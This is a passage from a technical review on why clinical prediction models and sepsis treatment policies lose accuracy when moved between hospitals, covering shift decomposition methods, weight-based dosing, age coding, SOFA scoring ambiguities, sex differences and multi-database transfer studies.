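Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, advise researchers to measure how much the patients in the development and validation samples differ before they look at performance. Researchers can fit a membership model, a logistic model that predicts from a patient's features and outcome which sample the patient belongs to. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the samples are nearly interchangeable. They can also compare the mean and standard deviation, in each sample, of the log-odds predicted by the model being validated.

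One study tested a model for diagnosing a blood clot in the leg, developed on 1,295 primary-care patients with an AUROC of 0.79. A second model, trained to distinguish these patients from those in another primary-care sample, had an AUROC of 0.56, so the two groups were much alike. The clot model's AUROC in the other sample was 0.76, but its predicted risks were systematically too high because only 16% of those patients had a clot, compared with 22% in the development sample. The listed features could not explain that difference.

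A hospital sample was easier to tell apart from the development sample, with a membership AUROC of 0.68, and its patients' risks varied more. The clot model's AUROC rose to 0.85 there, but its predictions were too low. In the paper's calibration figure, patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a true risk of about 32%. AUROC alone would suggest that the model worked best in the hospital sample, but that was where it underestimated risk the most.

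This approach requires patient-level data from the development sample, which outsiders often can't get. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds with every new model. A hospital with a private cohort could do the same for any public model it tests, without releasing patient records.

### Splitting a change into parts

The benchmarks show how much of a change in the AUROC comes from the patient mix as a whole, but not which features account for it. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues also separate out the effect of patient mix for whole samples in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*. Other methods attribute a change to particular features, and most of them start from the average loss, such as the Brier score.

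Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the basic split as follows. Let Z₀(x) be the model's average loss for patients with features x when the outcome risks are those of the source, and Z₁(x) the same with the target's outcome risks. Let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the source's and the target's patients. Then

change in loss = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

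The bracket is the effect of covariate shift, and the last term is the effect of concept shift.

A hypothetical model predicts a 10% risk of death for younger patients and 30% for older ones, and both predictions are correct at the source. Its average Brier loss is 0.09 for younger patients and 0.21 for older ones. Older patients make up 20% of patients at the source and 50% at the target. Their risk of death is also 50% at the target, while the model still predicts 30%, which raises their average loss to 0.29.

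| Patient mix | Outcome risks | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.114 |
| Target | Source | 0.150 |
| Source | Target | 0.130 |
| Target | Target | 0.190 |

The total change is 0.076. If the mix changes first, the mix accounts for 0.036 and the changed risk for 0.040. If the risk changes first, the mix accounts for 0.060 and the changed risk for 0.016. Each change has a larger effect when it comes second, and neither order is the right one. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, averages each change's contribution over both orders, which gives 0.048 to the mix and 0.028 to the changed risk.

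Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply this rule to many parts of the distribution at once. An analyst first draws a causal graph showing which variables directly influence others. The graph splits the joint distribution into factors, such as the distribution of age, the distribution of vital signs given age, and the risk of death given its direct causes. For each subset of factors, the analyst then imagines a hybrid population that takes those factors from the target and the rest from the source.

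No such hybrid population exists, so the method estimates the model's loss in it by reweighting the source patients. If a certain kind of patient is three times as common in the hybrid as in the source, each such patient counts three times. The weights come from classifiers trained to distinguish source from target patients. The Shapley value of each factor is its average effect on the loss over all orders of switching the factors from source to target. These values add up to the total change in loss, and a factor that is the same in both places gets zero.

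### From the Midwest to the South

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care from vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. They trained the model on the four eICU hospitals with the most data in the American Midwest and applied it to the four with the most data in the South. To imitate a hospital with little data, they used only 250 randomly chosen patients from the South. Earlier work had found little loss of performance between these regions, so they also removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern data to create a larger shift.

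The Brier score rose by 0.0366. Using the method, the researchers attributed 0.0108 of this (29.5%) to the distribution of age. They then added older Midwestern patients to the training data and retrained the model. Its performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the loss of performance between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the merged data of both regions or on the 250 Southern patients alone.

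The result shows that the method can find a shift the researchers planted. It is weaker evidence about the other 70.5%, because nobody knows how much of the change the remaining factors caused. The sample was also small. At eICU's overall mortality of 5.5%, 250 patients would include about 14 deaths, which is very few for estimating how the risk of death differs between two regions. Zhang and colleagues note some variance in the weights.

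Attributing part of the change in Brier score to age also doesn't mean that the model was right about older patients. They may add to the score because their outcomes are less certain, which no model can change, or because the model was trained on too few of them to learn their risks. Since more data on older patients helped, at least part of age's share in this study came from a fault in the model. A hospital that takes "age explains 30%" to mean only that its patients are different could leave a fixable error in place.

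### What attribution assumes

The method requires that the analyst knows the causal graph, that the data include every variable in it, and that the factors change independently of one another. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient in the target population also appears in the source data. If the Boston data include no patients of a certain kind seen in Seoul, reweighting can't make up for their absence.

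The causal graph matters most, because the same change in loss can have different causes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts y from x. If x influences y and the average of x changes, the whole change in loss is attributed to x. If y influences x and the average of y changes, the loss changes by the same amount, but all of the change is attributed to y. In intensive care, this is the choice between covariate shift and label shift. Data from ordinary care generally can't show which way the influence runs, so clinicians have to supply that knowledge.

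Recent methods replace the graph with other assumptions. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) also explain that assumptions are needed because infinitely many changes could turn the source data into the target data. They assume that only a few variables have shifted and that the distribution of the others, given those variables and the outcome, is unchanged. The method reweights the source patients so that the histograms of a candidate set of variables match the target's, while keeping the weights as even as possible. It then selects the smallest set that brings the reweighted source close enough to the target.

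Reweighting is attractive to a new hospital because it requires no outcome data from that hospital. But the hospital cannot detect concept shift without outcomes. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that no reweighting method can give accurate estimates when no single model works well in both populations.

*ShapShift* (2026), which proposes its own attribution method, describes earlier methods as either relying on causal assumptions, the structure of the shift or domain knowledge, or giving only a coarse attribution. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the causal approach to models that outline structures in medical images. For example, it estimates the effect of changing the annotation protocol while keeping the scanner settings the same.

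SHIFT, a method from Singh and colleagues, tests hypotheses instead of dividing up the change, so it does not need the graph. It first looks for any sufficiently large subgroup whose loss has grown by more than a chosen tolerance, and checks whether covariate shift or a changed outcome risk is responsible. It then tests whether a shift in only a few variables is enough to explain the increase in those subgroups.

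The researchers used the method on a model that predicts unplanned readmission, which they moved from an academic hospital (7,468 records) to a safety-net hospital (6,515 records) that serves a different population. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's data. For both kinds of shift, the method ranked the number of emergency-department visits as the leading explanation. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted that number differently. After they corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup, so part of the apparent difference between patients came from how the hospitals extracted their data.

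*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes another readmission model, which was trained on the general population and performed worse on heart-failure patients. The loss came mainly from covariate shift, and two diagnoses related to drugs and substance use made the largest estimated contributions.

SHIFT can give misleading results for a hospital with few patients. Its second stage flags a set of variables as a possible explanation when a test fails to rule that set out, and with little data the test can rule out very few sets. Even with 8,000 simulated patients from each population, the first stage detected a change in outcome risk that had been built into the data in only 56% of runs. With Seoul's 599 patients, SHIFT would probably miss many real changes at the first stage and flag too many variables at the second.

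## How age, weight, severity and sex each act on a model

Attribution methods can assign a share of a model's extra error to age or weight, but they don't show how an older or lighter patient ends up with a wrong prediction or a wrong dose. That depends on the model's inputs as well as on the patients. Let a stand for one characteristic, such as age, and x for the features the model uses. Among patients with the same x, the risk is an average over the values of a:

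P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | x, a) P(a | x).

Suppose two hospitals differ only in how old their patients are. For a model that uses age, this is covariate shift, and its predictions can be right at both hospitals. A model that doesn't use age learns the average risk under the first hospital's age mix. That average is different at the second hospital, so for this model the age difference is concept shift.

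### Weight: the same order is a larger dose

Sepsis policies usually recommend two treatments at once, in different units. In the line of research that Lim and colleagues follow, the vasopressor dose is in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, while the fluid dose is in millilitres per four hours, whatever the patient weighs. Lim and colleagues' policies choose one of five levels for each treatment, and the paper reports no change to the units. The table shows three orders calculated for a patient of average weight in MIMIC-III and in Seoul.

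| Order | 83.3 kg (MIMIC-III) | 57.2 kg (Seoul) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mL of fluid over four hours | 6.0 mL/kg | 8.7 mL/kg |
| The same order, repeated for 24 hours | 36.0 mL/kg | 52.4 mL/kg |
| Norepinephrine at 0.1 µg/kg/min | 8.3 µg/min | 5.7 µg/min |

The lighter patient gets 46% more fluid per kilogram from the same order, and after a day the difference is 16 mL/kg. This matters because excess fluid can collect in the lungs. Norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor, needs no correction for weight because it is already ordered by patient weight. The weight gap between Boston and Seoul therefore affects only the fluid doses in such a policy.

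The table probably overstates the error, because part of the Boston patients' extra weight is presumably fat, which needs less fluid per kilogram than other tissue. If 500 mL is right for the average Boston patient, the right volume for the average Seoul patient is between 343 mL (the same dose per kilogram) and 500 mL.

A policy that takes weight as an input could learn to recommend less fluid for lighter patients, but only if its training data include such patients. If weights follow a bell curve, about a sixth of the Seoul cohort weigh less than 44 kg. The same calculation gives about 5% for MIMIC-III, and the real share is probably lower because few adults are that light. A policy that doesn't take weight as an input can't make this adjustment. Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a sepsis policy on 33 physiological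 features that vary over time. These may not include weight, which hardly changes during a stay.

The weight gap is measured and the arithmetic is certain, but the gap has not yet been shown to cause wrong recommendations. Lim and colleagues attribute the mixed results of moving their policies between hospitals to data quality and changes in sepsis care over time, and they did not test weight. Weight can't explain why their MIMIC-III policy did worse in Seoul than their MIMIC-IV policy, since the two Boston cohorts have the same average weight. It could still have made both policies worse than they would have been if trained on lighter patients. The researchers could check for an effect of weight by sorting the Seoul patients by weight and comparing the recommended volume per kilogram in the lightest and heaviest thirds.

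### Doses per kilogram can still mislead

Doses per kilogram are comparable between hospitals only if staff order and record them in the same way. *Evaluation of Dose Requirements Using Weight-Based versus Non-Weight-Based Dosing of Norepinephrine* compared the two methods in 189 patients with septic shock. The median dose needed to reach the target blood pressure was 0.05 µg/kg/min with weight-based dosing and 0.07 µg/kg/min without it. The two groups had similar average characteristics, so the way staff ordered the drug may account for the difference. Half of the patients weighed between about 70 and 100 kg, so the study provides little evidence about patients as light as those in Seoul.

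Suppose a hospital starts every patient on 5 µg/min. The records would show this as 0.06 µg/kg/min for a patient of 83.3 kg and 0.09 µg/kg/min for one of 57.2 kg. A policy trained on such records would treat the lighter patient's dose as a stronger treatment, although both pumps were set to the same rate.

Norepinephrine's chemical form causes a larger discrepancy than body weight does. Manufacturers sell the drug as a salt, and some hospitals record the weight of the salt while others record the weight of the active molecule, called the base. For the tartrate salt the ratio is about two to one, so 0.10 µg/kg/min in one database can be the same treatment as 0.05 in another. By comparison, body weights in Boston and Seoul differ by a factor of 1.46. According to *The impact of norepinephrine dose reporting heterogeneity on mortality prediction*, the formulation varies between countries and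 even within them. In two large surveys, about half of the respondents didn't know which form their unit reported.

### Ventilators and heparin

Ventilator settings show how a better unit can remove most of a weight difference. The tidal volume is the amount of air in each breath. Lung size depends on height much more than on fat, so clinicians scale the volume to ideal body weight, usually with this formula:

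ideal weight in kg = 50 (men) or 45.5 (women) + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4).

Median actual weights in Liu and colleagues' Beijing and MIMIC-III cohorts differed by 16%, but the ideal weights calculated for men of the cohorts' median heights differed by only 4% (61.5 kg and 64.2 kg). The shift between these hospitals would therefore be much smaller for a policy that recommends millilitres per kilogram of ideal weight than for one that uses actual weight.

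*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) describes a policy trained on 21,595 eICU stays and tested on 5,105 MIMIC-IV stays. It recommends a low, medium or high tidal volume per kilogram of ideal weight, together with two other settings. The researchers didn't compare this policy with one that sets tidal volume in plain millilitres, so the advantage of the per-kilogram unit is based on arithmetic, not on a measured result.

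The formula also makes the policy depend on height and sex. The researchers excluded patients for whom either was missing. A hospital that swaps the codes for male and female would set the wrong volume for every patient. For a woman 155 cm tall, the formula gives 47.9 kg. If the record lists her as a man, it gives 52.4 kg, and each breath would be 9% too large.

Hospital protocols set the dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, by body weight, and clinicians adjust it after a clotting test four to six hours later. *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Park and Lee, 2024) used 1,911 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. Its policy chooses between no heparin and five ranges of heparin units, with no reference to weight.

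The average patient in that study weighed 89.4 kg, 6 kg more than in the MIMIC-III sepsis cohort. An hourly dose of 1,000 units is 11.2 units/kg for that patient and 17.5 units/kg, or 56% more, for the average Seoul patient. The policy may adjust for this because weight is one of its 16 inputs. However, its inputs exclude the main clotting test, the activated partial thromboplastin time, because the researchers used it to define the reward. If a dose were too strong for a light patient, the policy would have to rely on other clotting measures to detect this. The researchers tested the policy only on MIMIC-III, so the possibility that it would overdose lighter patients elsewhere is an inference from its design.

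### Age: the oldest patients share one value

American privacy rules treat any age above 89 as identifying information, so the American databases merge the oldest patients into one group. MIMIC-III shifts their dates of birth, which makes them appear to be about 300 years old. The public sepsis code for MIMIC-III replaces these ages with 91.4 years. MIMIC-IV lists the oldest patients as 91, and eICU lists them as "> 89". AmsterdamUMCdb gives every patient an age group, and the highest group is 80 and over.

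Forgetting this step would distort the average age. It would also inflate the standard deviation, to more than 50 years if 5% of a cohort had a recorded age of 300. Lim and colleagues report a standard deviation of 16.9 years for MIMIC-III, so they evidently did this step.

A less obvious problem arises at the new hospital, whose private records contain exact ages. MIMIC's training data has no ages between 92 and 105. A logistic model trained on it would keep adding risk for each year beyond 91, while a model built from decision trees would give a patient of 99 the same risk as one of 91 if the other features were equal. Either could be wrong, and the public data can't show which. The simplest precaution is to apply the database's rule to the local records before running the model, so that every age over 89 becomes 91.4. The merging of ages is documented, but its effect on a model moved between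 hospitals is only inferred here.

Sparse data can also cause errors for patients well below 90. In Zhang and colleagues' eICU experiment, for example, adding older Midwestern patients to the training data improved predictions in the South.

### A score that works less well in the old

The clearest evidence on age comes from SOFA-2, an update of the SOFA score published in October 2025. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* reports validation on more than 3 million admissions but no systematic comparison of subgroups. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared subgroups among 64,015 patients in MIMIC-IV in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*. They fitted a logistic model that predicts death in the ICU from the first-day score alone, then checked it in each group.

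The AUROC was 0.85 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.72 for those aged 75 and over. If AUROC ≈ Φ(s/√2) holds in both groups, where s is the spread of the log-odds, then s is a little more than half as large for the older patients as for the younger ones. Judging by the calibration intercepts, the odds of death were on average about 1.5 times the predicted odds for the older patients and about 0.64 times for the younger ones. A predicted risk of 10% would then correspond to an actual risk of about 14% in the older group and 7% in the younger one.

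This is concept shift of the kind described at the start of this section, since the model has no input for age. Among patients with a score of 10, mortality was 19.3% at ages 18 to 44 and 24.5% at 75 and over. In a unit where a fifth of the patients with this score were in the older group and the rest in the younger one, mortality would average 20.3%. In a unit where three fifths were older, it would average 22.4%, only two points higher despite the very different age mix. Average age differs by less than three years between Seoul and Boston, so age probably contributes little to any error there.

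Adding age to the model would correct the average predicted risk in each age group, but the model would still rank older patients by risk less accurately than younger ones. Ellen and colleagues suggest this is because acute measurements miss a patient's chronic illnesses and reserves. They cite earlier work in which adding a frailty measure to SOFA did not meaningfully improve predictions in older adults, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. Other possible causes are delirium in patients with dementia and decisions to withdraw treatment.

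The model in *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* detected a smaller share of the deaths among patients under 50 than among older ones, with a difference of 0.08 in the paper's fairness measure. This is consistent with the SOFA-2 result because younger patients mostly have low risks, so fewer of those who die cross a fixed threshold, even if the model ranks them well. A hospital with younger patients than the source database could see both more missed deaths and a higher AUROC.

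### Limits on treatment

Doctors sometimes decide not to start or continue life support for a very old patient, and how often they do so varies by country and hospital. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients over the age of 80, and the two groups have identical records. At both hospitals, 80 of the patients receive full treatment, and 16 of those die in the ICU. At the first hospital, doctors withdraw treatment from the other 20, who all die in the ICU. At the second, doctors continue treating the other 20, of whom 10 die in the ICU, eight die later on a ward and two survive.

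ICU mortality is 36% at the first hospital and 26% at the second, while 90-day mortality is 36% and 34% if nobody else dies. The same practice therefore produces a large concept shift in ICU mortality and a small one in 90-day mortality. Ellen and colleagues used death in the ICU as the outcome, and Lim and colleagues used 90-day survival, which should be less sensitive to this difference.

A treatment policy could also learn that low doses are dangerous for older patients, because the records of patients whose doctors limited treatment show low doses followed by death. The public sepsis code's filter for vasopressors that stopped shortly before death would miss patients who never received vasopressors.

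The size of these effects has not been measured. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, warn that cultural differences in end-of-life decisions may affect observed outcomes and calibration, but they present no data. Ellen and colleagues could not account for such decisions in MIMIC-IV. A hospital that records treatment limits could at least compare a model's calibration in patients with and without them.

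### Severity: real differences and recorded ones

If the patients at a new hospital really are sicker, and both hospitals record severity in the same way, the difference is covariate shift, and a correct model that uses the SOFA score stays calibrated. The model can lose calibration when patients with the same score are sicker at one hospital than at the other.

The coma score is the most vulnerable part of a severity score because researchers disagree about how to score sedated patients. Ellen and colleagues used the worst score in the first 24 hours because they couldn't reliably tell whether staff had measured it before or after sedation. *Comparative performance of APACHE II, SOFA, and Charlson Comorbidity Index* used the score from before the breathing tube, or a normal score of 15 if that was missing. The algorithm in *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)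 Score* treats scores under sedation as impossible to assess and uses the last score before ventilation. The table applies the first two rules to three hypothetical patients who now have a breathing tube and are deeply sedated, each with a recorded coma score of 3.

| Patient before the tube | SOFA brain points, worst score of the day | SOFA brain points, score before the tube, or 15 |
|---|---|---|
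| Awake, score of 15 on record | 4 | 0 |
| In a coma, score of 5 on record | 4 | 4 |
| In a coma, no score on record | 4 | 0 |

The first rule can't distinguish the awake patient from the two in a coma, and the second misses the patient whose score nobody recorded. Suppose a model has learned that each SOFA point multiplies the odds of death by 1.3. Four extra points multiply the odds by 2.9, which raises a 10% risk to 24%. If a hospital uses a different rule from the source, predictions for individual patients can therefore be very wrong even when the patients are no different.

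Errors in this component matter more than errors in the others, at least for the new score, SOFA-2. In *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, the brain component was the strongest predictor of death within 30 days, and the researchers favour carrying forward the score from before sedation. The scale also leaves room for judgement in patients who are not sedated, and *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, a January 2026 review, notes that its subjectivity can lead to scoring discrepancies.

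Seoul's lower coma scores account for roughly 0.9 points of its 1.0-point gap in SOFA score from MIMIC-III. With the same hypothetical factor of 1.3 per point, those 0.9 points would raise a predicted risk of 24% to about 29%. The higher prediction may be right if the low scores reflect brain damage, but if they reflect sedation, a SOFA-based model from Boston would overestimate the risk by about five percentage points.

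The inputs to Lim and colleagues' treatment policies, which recommend doses, have the same ambiguity. The numerical inputs omit mechanical ventilation, so they don't distinguish a sedated patient with a healthy brain from a patient in a coma. Some of the policies also use clinical notes, which may mention the breathing tube. Whether the ambiguity changes the policies' recommendations is untested.

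### Weight, missing tests and drugs inside the score

The SOFA score also depends on the norepinephrine dose. In the original version, a dose of up to 0.1 µg/kg/min gives three points and a higher dose gives four. A pump rate of 7 µg/min is 0.08 µg/kg/min for the average MIMIC-III patient and 0.12 for the average Seoul patient, so the Seoul patient scores one point more. Confusing norepinephrine's salt and base forms can also change the score, since 0.12 µg/kg/min of the tartrate is about 0.06 of the base. Some of the difference in recorded severity between two hospitals may come from differences in weight or labelling.

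Missing tests have a similar effect. Bilirubin, the blood test for the liver component, was missing for 58% of the patients in Ellen and colleagues' study, and they counted missing values as normal, as the developers of SOFA-2 had done. A liver score of zero in Boston therefore often means that nobody ordered the test, while at a hospital that tests everyone it means that the liver is working. Patients with the same recorded score then have different risks at the two hospitals, which is concept shift. The rule is still reasonable within a single hospital. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* found that counting unmeasured components as normal and carrying earlier values forward predicted deaths better in its data than a statistical method for filling the gaps.

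SOFA-2 resolves some ambiguities but adds others. Lobo and colleagues note that it has explicit rules for sedated patients, limits on treatment and units without advanced equipment. But it also gives at least one brain point to any patient who receives drug treatment for delirium, and the specification didn't list the drugs. Ellen and colleagues chose them with critical care physicians and included dexmedetomidine, which is also a common sedative. The same code could therefore produce higher severity scores at a hospital that sedates many patients with this drug.

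SOFA-2 also accepts a reading from a pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin, when a blood sample is not available. These devices tend to overestimate oxygen in patients with dark skin, so the lung score may be too low in a population with more such patients. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how this measurement error affects treatment in MIMIC-IV and eICU. They found minimal effects on whether patients went on a ventilator and more pronounced effects on how long they stayed on it. The size of the effects differed between the two databases. The study supports a link from skin colour to measurement and treatment, but the claim that this biases severity models is an inference.

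The reason for admission can change the meaning of a score even when every input is accurate. SOFA-2 performed differently in patients with sepsis and patients with trauma in the same 30-day mortality study. A hospital whose ICU admits mostly trauma patients could therefore see concept shift in a SOFA-based model, unless the model also uses the diagnosis.

### Sex: fewer women, and gaps that change

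*Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* (2024) reports that women made up 42.1% of 30,440 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and 38.8% of 4,390 in AmsterdamUMCdb. The MIMIC-IV figure is another reason to doubt the sex row in Lim and colleagues' baseline table.

Although women are under-represented in the MIMIC-IV cohort, it still has enough of them for a model to learn from. It contains about 12,800 women, and if the two sexes were equally variable, an average for women would be only about 17% less precise than one for men. The Seoul cohort is 37% women, but that is only about 222 patients, of whom perhaps 53 died, which is far too few to estimate how each risk factor acts in women.

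Mortality is also slightly higher for women than for men, at 17.0% against 15.7% in MIMIC-IV and 22.3% against 21.7% in Amsterdam. These rates are calculated from the shares of women among survivors and non-survivors in *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care*. Women may be older or sicker on admission, so these figures alone don't show that a model would predict their risk inaccurately.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested whether a gap between the sexes changes when a model is used in a new setting. They split MIMIC-III into a source group of 17,641 patients in the medical, surgical and trauma units and a target group of 10,442 patients in the two cardiac units. A recurrent neural network, a model for sequences, used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would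 stay longer than three days.

The difference in accuracy between men and women was 1% in the general units and 2.7% in the cardiac units. The gap between their average predictions also grew, from 0.002 to 0.016. Men made up 50% of the source data, which the model was trained on, and 65% of the target data, so a shortage of women in the training data can't explain the larger gaps.

The 1.7-point increase in the accuracy gap between men and women could be chance. The researchers held back a tenth of the source patients for testing, about 880 men and 880 women. If the accuracy is around 75%, a gap between two groups of that size has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the 1% gap is indistinguishable from zero. The 2.7% gap in the cardiac units is more certain, because it is about three standard errors from zero if the researchers tested the model on all of the target patients.

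Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph and tested each part of it for shifts. For example, to test whether chronic illnesses differed for reasons other than age and sex, they weighted the patients so that age and sex matched in the two groups of units, then compared the averages. Age, sex, five of the 30 chronic conditions and the treatments shifted. The researchers found no significant further change in laboratory results, vital signs or the outcome, though they caution that such tests can miss changes when data are scarce. They attribute the shift mainly to the reason for admission, which was not one of the model's inputs. Both groups of units belong to one hospital, so patient populations can differ enough to produce a shift even within a single hospital.

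Correcting the age gap in the general units (the source) widened it in the cardiac units (the target). Accuracy initially differed by about 7% between age groups in both, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. When the researchers adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates between age groups, the gap fell to 0.8% in the general units and rose to 11.4% in the cardiac units. They did not repeat this experiment for sex, but an adjustment for sex could fail in the same way if the pattern of errors reverses.

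Newer studies mostly find small gaps between the sexes, though they measure them in one setting rather than before and after a model is moved. In Ellen and colleagues' data, SOFA-2 had an AUROC of 0.77 for both sexes, but its calibration differed. A predicted risk of 10% corresponded to actual mortality of about 11% for women and 9% for men. The differences disappeared at scores of 15 and above, where about 61% of both sexes died. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a mortality model for 143,049 general-medicine patients, not intensive-care patients, at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. The model's performance varied by age but was consistent across the sexes.

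*Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* also reports little difference by sex, based on a demographic parity score of 0.92. Demographic parity compares how often a model flags men and women, so a good score doesn't show that the flags are equally accurate for both.

Creatinine, the blood test SOFA-2 uses to score the kidneys, may be one reason for the score's calibration difference. Muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have the same creatinine as a man but worse kidney function. The same would apply to older and lighter patients. This is a physiological argument that Ellen and colleagues did not test.

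The difference in risk between the sexes is too small for the sex mix alone to change a model's average predictions much. In SOFA-2 the difference is about 0.21 in log-odds. Moving from 44% women to 37%, the most plausible figures for MIMIC-III and Seoul respectively, would change the average log-odds by 0.015, or about 0.3 percentage points at a risk of 24%. Errors that affect women in particular are a more serious concern, and Seoul's cohort is too small to detect them. With 222 women, 377 men and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error of the accuracy gap between the sexes is 3.7 points, so a gap as large as the one in the cardiac units would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

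## What happens when risk-prediction models move between hospitals

Researchers have tested only a minority of intensive-care prediction models at a second hospital. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* identified 572 studies that predicted acute deterioration in adult patients from routine records, of which 84 (14.7%) included a test on data from elsewhere. The share of studies with such a test rose from 7% (2 of 28) in 2018 to 24% (32 of 134) in 2022.

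Of the 84 studies, 82 reported an AUROC. On average, it was 0.037 lower on the new data than on the original data (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, which is far more variation than chance would explain. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The median loss was therefore close to 0.05, slightly more than the pooled average, which gives less weight to extreme results. Models that predicted death lost about as much as models that predicted other outcomes.

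A correct model could lose 0.037 in AUROC, the average loss, just because the new patients vary less in risk. AUROC is approximately Φ(s/√2), where s is the spread of the patients' log-odds, so a model with an AUROC of 0.84 would fall to 0.80 if that spread narrowed by about 14%. The average loss therefore doesn't show that the models were wrong. Losses of 0.2 or more are much harder to explain this way, because the spread would have to shrink by more than half.

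The average may also be a poor guide for a hospital outside the United States. Of the 84 studies, 77 used at least one American dataset, and 36 used only MIMIC and eICU. Only four used South Korean data. The review could not compare losses by data source, because just 14 studies used neither MIMIC nor eICU. Its average also rests on the assumption that validated and unvalidated models are alike. Researchers who plan validation from the start may build sturdier models, in which case the unvalidated models would lose more.

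### Four databases with the same features

The 82 studies used different features and definitions. Rockenschaub and colleagues removed much of that variation by processing 311,400 ICU stays from Amsterdam, Bern, eICU and MIMIC-IV with the same code. Each model used 52 features: age, sex, height, weight and 48 vital signs, laboratory tests and similar measurements. It had no information on chronic illnesses, drugs or procedures. The researchers predicted death in the ICU once per stay. Every hour, they also predicted whether sepsis or acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) would begin within the next six hours. They trained a model on each database and tested it on all four.

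Models trained on MIMIC-IV or eICU transferred best, particularly between those two databases. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.210, from 0.885 to about 0.675, when the kidney-injury model trained in Amsterdam was applied to eICU. Locally trained kidney-injury models reached at least 0.826 in every database, so at most about 0.06 of the drop can be due to eICU's patients being harder to rank. The other 0.15 or more arose because relationships the model learned in Amsterdam didn't hold in eICU.

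The researchers also trained models on three databases together and tested them on the fourth. The table compares these imported models with local ones, for the six cases where the paper's text gives the local score. (Other parts of the paper give local scores that differ by up to 0.02.)

| Outcome | Tested on | Local model | Model from the other three | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the ICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.028 |
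| Death in the ICU | Bern | 0.842 | 0.791 | 0.051 |
| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.856 | 0.029 |
| Kidney injury | Bern | 0.826 | 0.683 | 0.143 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.787 | 0.029 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 | 0.030 |

Because both models in each row are tested on the same patients, the losses can't come from patients who are harder to rank. Four of the six losses are about 0.03, and the two large ones are both in Bern. Age and sex can't explain Bern's results, because its patients have the same median age and nearly the same share of women as Amsterdam's, where the kidney-injury model lost only 0.029.

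The cause is more likely to be something about how Bern treats or records its patients. For example, its database stores heart rate about 30 times as often as MIMIC-IV does. The models received a flag for each missing value, so they could learn from how often staff measured something. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

### Why Europe to America is the harder direction

European models lost more performance in American hospitals than American models did in other American hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues report that an earlier study of sepsis prediction found the same pattern. They suggest that European units admit sicker patients, so models trained there don't fit milder cases. Amsterdam's ICU mortality of 15.8%, against 5.5% in eICU, supports this. But Bern's mortality was 8.2%, close to the 7.3% in MIMIC-IV, so severity is a weaker explanation for models from Bern.

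The amount of training data is another possible cause. Amsterdam contributed 20,636 stays and Bern 32,338, compared with 75,652 from MIMIC-IV and 182,774 from eICU. A model trained on fewer patients tends to be worse everywhere, and comparing transfer in opposite directions doesn't separate this effect from differences between the populations.

The databases also differ in how outcomes are measured and defined. Kidney injury affected 18.6% of eligible stays in Amsterdam and 37.9% in eICU. Kidney injury is defined by a rise in creatinine or low urine output, so a hospital that measures either one more often will find more cases. Bern and eICU have little or no data on microbiological cultures, so the researchers defined suspected infection there by antibiotics alone, while in Amsterdam and Boston they also required a culture. They excluded 80 of eICU's 208 hospitals from the sepsis analysis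 because those hospitals had no sepsis cases, which almost certainly reflects missing records. When a sepsis model moves between these databases, part of its drop in performance may come from predicting a slightly different event.

### Similar patients, lower AUROC

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, October 2026) is the best test so far of what happens when the average patient barely changes. Pike trained models on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients to predict in-hospital death from the first 48 hours of ICU data, then tested them, without refitting, on later patients from the same Boston hospital and on eICU patients from 204 hospitals.

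Pike built the models in three layers. The first used mainly the latest recorded values, the second added summaries of how each measurement had changed, and the third added observation patterns (how often and when staff had taken the measurements).

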